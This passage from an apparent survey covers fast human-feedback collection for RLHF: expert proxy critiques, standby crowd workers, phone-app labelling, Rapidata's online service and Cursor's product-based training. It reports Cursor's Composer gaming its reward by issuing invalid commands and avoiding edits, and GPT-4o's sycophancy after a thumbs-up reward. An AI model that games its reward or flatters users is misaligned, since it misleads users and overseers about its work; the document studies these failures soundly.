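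In one version, the researchers put the expert's feedback into the proxy's instructions as a marking guide. The policy trained against the proxy for 50 steps, and then the expert scored 100 new outputs. Training continued unless the expert's scores had dropped noticeably, which meant the policy was over-optimising. In that case, the researchers stopped and wrote a new guide from fresh feedback.

In another version, they retrained the proxy at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps to reproduce the expert's critiques. They didn't wait for over-optimisation, because the retrained proxies were harder to exploit.

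The table shows how much of the possible improvement each version achieved, where 100% means as much as training directly on the expert's scores.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Marking guide, rewritten after over-optimisation | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
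| Proxy retrained at fixed intervals | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The marking guide was no better than the untrained proxy for the research plans. For the stories, nearly all of the guide's benefit came from its first version rather than the later rewrites. Changing the proxy's parameters evidently works much better than changing its instructions.

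The written critiques were essential. When the researchers trained the proxy on scores alone, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. Critiques alone worked as well as critiques with scores, so experts could skip the scores. The marking guides didn't improve when the researchers chose which outputs the expert should read, either by how much the proxy's scores varied or by how far they differed from the expert's.

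The expert was another language model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, so its feedback came without the delay of human labelling. Human experts might disagree more with one another, which would make their judgement harder for a proxy to learn. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

Using human experts would delay the two versions in different ways. The version with the marking guide requires checking 100 outputs after every 50 training steps, which takes about 17 hours of work if an expert needs ten minutes to read and criticise each one. Nobody knows in advance which check will reveal a problem and require several hundred more readings. The smallest fixed-interval version for stories needs 1,500 critiques every 500 steps, or 250 hours of work. That is much more reading at once, but the team can book the experts ahead and have them work in parallel.

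## Reaching more labellers through crowds, phones and products

A team has to book experts ahead, but almost anyone can say which of two pictures looks better. For questions like that, the team can keep crowd workers on standby or ask people inside products they already use, such as a phone game or a code editor.

### Paying people to stand by

Around 2010, the fastest crowdsourcing systems took 56 seconds on average to return a single unchecked answer. Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011), in *Crowds in Two Seconds*, removed most of that delay by hiring workers on Mechanical Turk before tasks arrived. Workers read the instructions, then left the page open while they did other work, and earned a standby fee of half a cent to one cent a minute. When a task arrived, the page played a chime and showed an alert.

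In a test with 280 workers, the response depended on how long they might have to wait:

| Longest possible wait | Median response time | Workers who came back |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.8 s | 87% |
| 2 minutes | 1.9 s | 83% |
| 5 minutes | 2.2 s | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 3.3 s | 66% |
| 30 minutes | 10.3 s | 49% |

In a second experiment with ten-minute waits, a 3-cent bonus for responding within two seconds raised the share of people who did so from 25% to 61%. Bernstein and colleagues calculated that a system should keep eight people on standby to have five at work within three seconds. At half a cent a minute each, those eight cost $2.40 an hour in total, which makes sense only if they can earn money elsewhere while they wait.

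One of the team's applications let a user photograph two options, such as two sweaters, and ask which looked better. With eight workers on standby, it returned five votes in 5–7 seconds. The workers' task was nearly the same as comparing two images for RLHF.

Once people arrive within seconds, most of the remaining delay is the time they take to answer. In Bernstein and colleagues' experience, short time limits stressed workers and led to poor results. They built a camera that asked a crowd to pick the best frame from a ten-second video. Their fastest method took 11.6 seconds, and the camera's users rated the photos it chose 5.8 out of 9 on average. A slower method, in which some workers proposed frames and others voted, took 41.9 seconds and scored 6.6. The ratings varied so much that the difference in quality is uncertain.

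These tests were small, with 8 to 15 workers on standby at a time. *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (2012) notes that the early systems were mostly prototypes, so it was unclear how well standby would work at large scale.

### Duplicating slow questions and replacing slow workers

A training round that needs every answer has to wait for the slowest one. Haas, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *CLAMShell*, studied about 60,000 Mechanical Turk tasks in which workers labelled summaries of medical papers. A new task waited a median of 36 minutes before anyone accepted it. Workers then took a median of 4 minutes to complete it, but the 90th percentile was over an hour. Even workers who averaged about a minute per task sometimes took an hour or more.

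CLAMShell pays workers 5 cents a minute to stay on standby, plus 2 cents per item labelled. When someone finishes and the batch has no new questions left, the system gives that person a copy of a question another worker is still answering. It keeps the first answer and moves the other worker on, paying them for the unfinished work. In live tests, duplication made labelling 2.5 to 5 times faster and at most doubled the cost. In simulation, it didn't matter which unfinished question the system copied, because the fast workers soon got through nearly all of them.

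The system also replaces people who are slow on average. Suppose a share $q$ of all available workers is slow, with a mean time of $\mu_s$, and the rest are fast, with a mean of $\mu_f$. After $n$ rounds of replacing every slow worker with a random newcomer, the expected mean time is

$$(1 - q^{n+1})\,\mu_f + q^{n+1}\mu_s$$

If half the workers take four minutes and half take one, the average falls from 2.5 minutes to 1.75 after one round of replacements and to 1.38 after two. The real pools improved more slowly, partly because people don't work at a constant speed. For tasks with five and ten images, replacement made labelling 1.3 and 1.8 times faster and cut the cost by 7–16%, since the team paid for less standby time. It made little difference for tasks with a single image.

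At first, the two techniques interfered with each other. Duplication cut slow workers off before they finished, so the system recorded only their quick answers and stopped replacing those workers. Haas and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how long the unfinished tasks would have taken. If a worker starts 20 tasks and completes 5, and other workers finish the remaining 15 first in an average of 10 seconds, the estimate for each unfinished task is $10 \times 20/5 = 40$ seconds.

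Active query selection works best in small batches, which can leave most of a crowd with nothing to do. CLAMShell also addresses this problem, by giving half the workers questions chosen for their value and the other half random ones. With this mix, a model trained on pictures of birds and aeroplanes reached 85% accuracy 1.2 times faster than with chosen questions alone, and 1.6 times faster than with random questions alone.

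When Haas and colleagues combined all their techniques, they collected 500 labels at 7.24 times the throughput of an ordinary Mechanical Turk job, not counting the time needed to fill the worker pool.

Standby could make schemes with many small rounds practical, such as the earlier example of 313 rounds of 64 labels, which would take overnight labellers about 315 days. If 64 people on standby each took seven minutes to compare a pair of long answers, labelling all 313 rounds would take about 36 hours. With short video clips, at four seconds a pair plus two seconds to respond, it would take about half an hour. In practice, each round would have to wait for the slowest of the 64 people, though duplication would help reduce that delay.

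Giving the same task to several workers and keeping only the first answer is riskier for preferences than for CLAMShell's images of digits, birds and aeroplanes, which each had one correct label. With preferences, the reward model would learn mostly from the people who decide fastest. A team could instead start the policy update with the first answers, let the slower workers finish, and use their comparisons the next time it refits the reward model. Letting them finish would also avoid a problem that Haas and colleagues noticed. When there were three workers for every task, the system often cut off even fast workers before they could finish, which frustrated them.

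### Labelling on phones

Phone apps can collect labels, a few seconds at a time, from people who would never sign up as labellers. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* (February 2026), the Swiss company Rapidata places questions in other companies' apps, such as Duolingo and Candy Crush, where users can answer one instead of watching an advertisement. The company says that 50–60% choose the question and that it can reach 15 to 20 million people.

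In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, two of its employees, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), used this network to compare four image generators. Within a few days, they collected over 2 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries, or about 15 each. A session had at most three comparisons and took 12.5 seconds on average. When the question depended on the image's caption, the caption appeared word by word so that people would read it. Such a session took about 15 seconds with two comparisons. The app translated everything into the language of the user's phone.

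For comparison, *ImageReward* (2023) describes working with a professional annotation company for two months to collect 136,892 compared pairs. The company's annotators also categorised the prompts and rated each image, so they did more work per image.

Phone labelling is fast only if the app has a large audience. *GameLabel-10K* (Zhou, 2024) put image comparisons into Armchair Commander, a mobile strategy game where players earned in-game currency for accurate answers. In three weeks, 188 players gave just under 10,000 usable labels, or about 20 an hour. Players answered five questions at a time. Zhou tried showing four images at once, as Ziegler and colleagues had done with text, but on a phone screen players missed details such as deformed hands.

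Zhou then trained an image generator to imitate the images players preferred. The generator followed prompts better, but its image quality dropped, as it also did when Zhou trained it on its own unfiltered images. This training was imitation rather than RLHF, and it took place after the labelling had finished.

The clearest test of RLHF with such a crowd is Rapidata's *Landing the Lunar Lander with Human Feedback*, which follows the method of Christiano and colleagues. The team collected 500 comparisons of short clips from a simple spacecraft game, then 200 more after every 500,000 training steps, for a total of 4,300 labels over 10 million steps. Labellers had to do well enough on seven practice pairs before they got real questions. By the end of training, the lander consistently came down slowly.

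This shows that a large, untrained crowd can teach a policy a simple task. Rapidata doesn't report latency or compare the crowd with contractors, so we can't tell how much time the crowd saved. The company suggests that the game's built-in reward would have produced less cautious landings, but it doesn't report a run with that reward. The caution may also have come from the instructions, which asked people to prefer slow landings.

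There is little evidence on whether labels from phones are as good as labels from desktop computers. *CrowdCafe* (2016) tested small jobs that people did on their phones in spare moments, for rewards such as coffee. The results were 93% correct when instructions were clear, but poor when instructions were ambiguous. *CrowdCafe* left a broad comparison with desktop work for later. In *Exploring Crowdworkers' Perceptions, Current Practices, and Desired Practices Regarding Using Non-Workstation Devices* (2024), 18% of workers complained about small screens and 18% about typing on phones and tablets. Some wanted alerts when suitable work appeared. These findings are workers' opinions and don't measure speed or accuracy.

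No published study seems to have given the same RLHF comparisons to phone and desktop users and measured speed, accuracy and dropout. Such a study would be fairly easy to run on Prolific, the only platform considered in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) that let researchers specify device type.

### Rapidata's Online RLHF

Rapidata's *Online RLHF* describes a service that connects this crowd to a training run. It works as follows:

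1. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of outputs, usually 4 to 16.
2. The training program submits the group with a target number of votes and a time limit, 300 seconds in the example.
3. People all over the world compare pairs from the group. Eight outputs form 28 possible pairs, and the system chooses the pairs expected to be most informative.
4. The service turns the votes into a ranking, using Elo or Bradley–Terry scores.
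5. The training program uses the votes to update the policy directly or to train a reward model.

If the time runs out first, the service returns the votes it has. According to Rapidata's developer documentation, *Ranking Flows*, a customer can set a minimum number of votes. If a group falls short, the service marks it as incomplete and returns the partial results. The shortest time limit is 60 seconds.

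Rapidata advertises 6,320 answers a minute and a delay of about 3 to 8 seconds per group, with hundreds of groups running at once. These figures can't all apply together. A single group that needs 500 votes would take 4.7 seconds if the whole crowd worked on it, but a hundred such groups would take about 8 minutes. If voting stopped after 300 seconds, each group would have about 316 votes. If each group needed only 28 votes, one per pair, all hundred would take 27 seconds.

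The company also quotes other speeds. Its home page promises over 8,000 answers a minute, *The fastest way to bring humans into your evaluation loop* gives up to 100,000 an hour, and VentureBeat reports both 5,500 people a minute and 1.5 million answers an hour. They may measure different things, such as all answers or only those from people who passed a test, but the choice matters a lot for planning:

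| Answers per minute | One group, 500 votes | 100 groups, 500 votes each | 100 groups, 28 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,667 (100,000 an hour) | 18 s | 30 min | 101 s |
| 5,500 | 5.5 s | 9.1 min | 31 s |
| 6,320 | 4.7 s | 7.9 min | 27 s |
| 8,000 | 3.8 s | 6.3 min | 21 s |
| 25,000 (1.5 million an hour) | 1.2 s | 2 min | 7 s |

All these times depend on people already answering at full speed when the groups arrive. Rapidata advises customers to "preheat" the system about five minutes before they need quick responses.

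There is less evidence from actual use. If the 2 million votes in the 2024 study took three days, the average was about 490 a minute, though the company may not have been working at full speed. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026), which used the service to evaluate images, reports thousands of responses in a few minutes. That supports a rate of around a thousand a minute but doesn't test the higher figures.

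Rapidata also says that the training loop never waits for people, but its documentation shows that this depends on how the customer writes the program. Only the request for a group's status returns immediately. In Rapidata's published code, requests for the ranking or the vote counts wait until the group is complete, has failed or has timed out. The company's own example requests both immediately after submitting a group, so as written it could stop at every training step for up to 300 seconds.

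To keep training, a program has to put each group aside, work on others, and check back later. The votes will be somewhat out of date by then. If the policy updates once a minute, a 300-second limit means that votes can be up to five updates old. Yan and colleagues found that PPO learned more slowly with that much staleness, although online DPO might be less affected.

A customer also has to choose between collecting many votes on a few groups of outputs and a few votes on many groups. With 500 votes on a group of eight outputs, each output appears in 125 comparisons, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With 28 votes, each output appears in seven comparisons, and the margin is about 37 points. A reward model can learn from groups this noisy because random errors average out over thousands of them, but if the votes are used directly as the reward, the policy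 is trained on the noise as well.

Rapidata's *Replace the reward model with real humans* proposes using people's votes in place of a reward model. A run as long as Ziegler and colleagues', with 2 million outputs in groups of eight, would need 7 million votes at 28 per group. Collecting them would take about 18 hours at 6,320 votes a minute. At 500 votes per group, the run would need 125 million votes and take about two weeks. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues considered scoring every output by hand prohibitively expensive. For images, people may now be able to vote quickly enough, but someone would still have to pay for the votes.

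### Learning from the people who use a product

A widely used product can collect feedback without hiring anyone. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the user's next edit through a feature called Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on whether users accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

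$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training needs no reward model, because each user's response is the reward.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), and the gain was mostly in fewer unwanted ones.

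Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In comparisons run on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

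These are rounds, as in batched collection, but they are far shorter than the roughly six weeks between versions of Meta's chatbots. Users can keep using the current version while the next one trains. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches to make progress because the signal is so noisy, so a product with few users couldn't copy the schedule.

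Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally threw away examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. They argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulated test, but this holds only if the reward captures what users want.

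OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment, so we don't know how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

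Before the release, a small trial with users looked favourable, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

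Ratings can also mislead because only some users give them. In this invented example, more people are satisfied with a frank answer, but a flattering one delights people enough to make them click:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 80% | 70% |
| Satisfied users who click thumbs-up | 1% | 3% |
| Dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down | 5% | 5% |
| Ratings per 10,000 users | 80 up, 100 down | 210 up, 150 down |
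| Share of ratings that are positive | 44% | 58% |

A policy trained on the ratings would learn to flatter. More users would make the 44% and 58% figures more precise but wouldn't reverse them. Asking a small random sample of users the next day whether the answer had helped would be slower but more informative.

### Questions that people can answer in seconds

Quick answers suit questions that depend mostly on first impressions, such as which image looks better, which voice sounds more natural or which of two one-line replies is friendlier. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read 50 words in a 12.5-second session, which is enough for two 25-word replies if there is nothing else to read.

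CH-Wang and colleagues' labellers took 419 seconds to compare two long answers, as long as 34 of those sessions. Dividing the comparison among 34 people wouldn't work well, because none of them could tell whether the end of an answer contradicts its beginning. Code is also hard to divide this way, and most people who play phone games can't read it.

Extra votes help only if people are right more often than not. If each person has a 60% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of 25 independent voters picks it 85% of the time. If a bug is easy to miss and the faulty program looks tidier, each person's chance might fall to 40%. The majority would then be right only 15% of the time, and even less often with more voters.

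Rapidata (2026) says it builds profiles of people's expertise and sends each person suitable questions. This may work for common skills such as speaking Swedish, but for rare skills, few qualified people will be using one of the apps at any given moment, so latency goes up again.

Products have an advantage because a programmer who uses Cursor already understands the task and has a reason to check the result. However, the feedback takes longer. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect users to give agents on longer tasks feedback only every few hours or less often. They also expect that feedback to be clearer, since the user will be judging finished work.

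### Who answers, and on what terms

A large crowd can still be unrepresentative. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's study over-represented Africa and younger people and under-represented Asia and North America. In Zhou's game, 16 of the 188 players gave nearly half the answers. A team can weight the answers by region or limit how many it takes from one person, but a strict limit slows collection.

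People who answer questions to get back to a game have good reason to tap at random. Rapidata makes them wait five seconds if they answer too fast, and it includes questions with obvious answers. Zhou's test questions paired an image made from the prompt with one made from a different prompt, and players who did badly went back to watching advertisements. More than a third of all answers were to these test questions. Even so, the average label came from a player who got 83% of them right, which is equivalent to knowing the answer two thirds of the time and guessing otherwise. Such tests catch people who ignore the prompt, but they can't measure how carefully someone considers a difficult choice.

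Image annotators can be screened carefully too. For most of its data, *HPSv3* (2025) admitted only annotators who agreed with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs, and had 9 to 19 people judge every pair. The rest came from choices Midjourney's users had already made on Discord.

Quality checks require a record of each person's past answers. Zhou stored only an anonymous identifier, the test results and which questions the player had labelled. VentureBeat reports that Rapidata also uses anonymous identifiers and doesn't collect names, though it builds up profiles over time. The privacy risk may be greater for the people who wrote the prompts. A team that sends real users' conversations to a public crowd could reveal private details to thousands of strangers, so it should use prompts written for the purpose or remove those details first.

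Pay is harder to judge when people receive game currency or skip an advertisement. Zhou estimated that the whole dataset cost the game about $8 in lost advertising, or 0.05 cents per answer including the tests. At four seconds an answer, that comes to 45 cents an hour. Players don't receive this as a wage, but the advertisement they chose to skip would have paid them no money either. If companies moved work from paid labellers to players at such prices, though, people who depend on labelling would lose income, and many of them already spend time waiting unpaid.

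Each method also interrupts people differently. Bernstein's workers had to drop other paid work within seconds of an alert, and earned the bonus for doing so. Rapidata's questions replace an advertisement, so users would have been interrupted anyway. Cursor learns from what programmers do with its suggestions, without asking them questions, but each unwanted suggestion is a distraction, and early versions of a policy produce the most unwanted suggestions.
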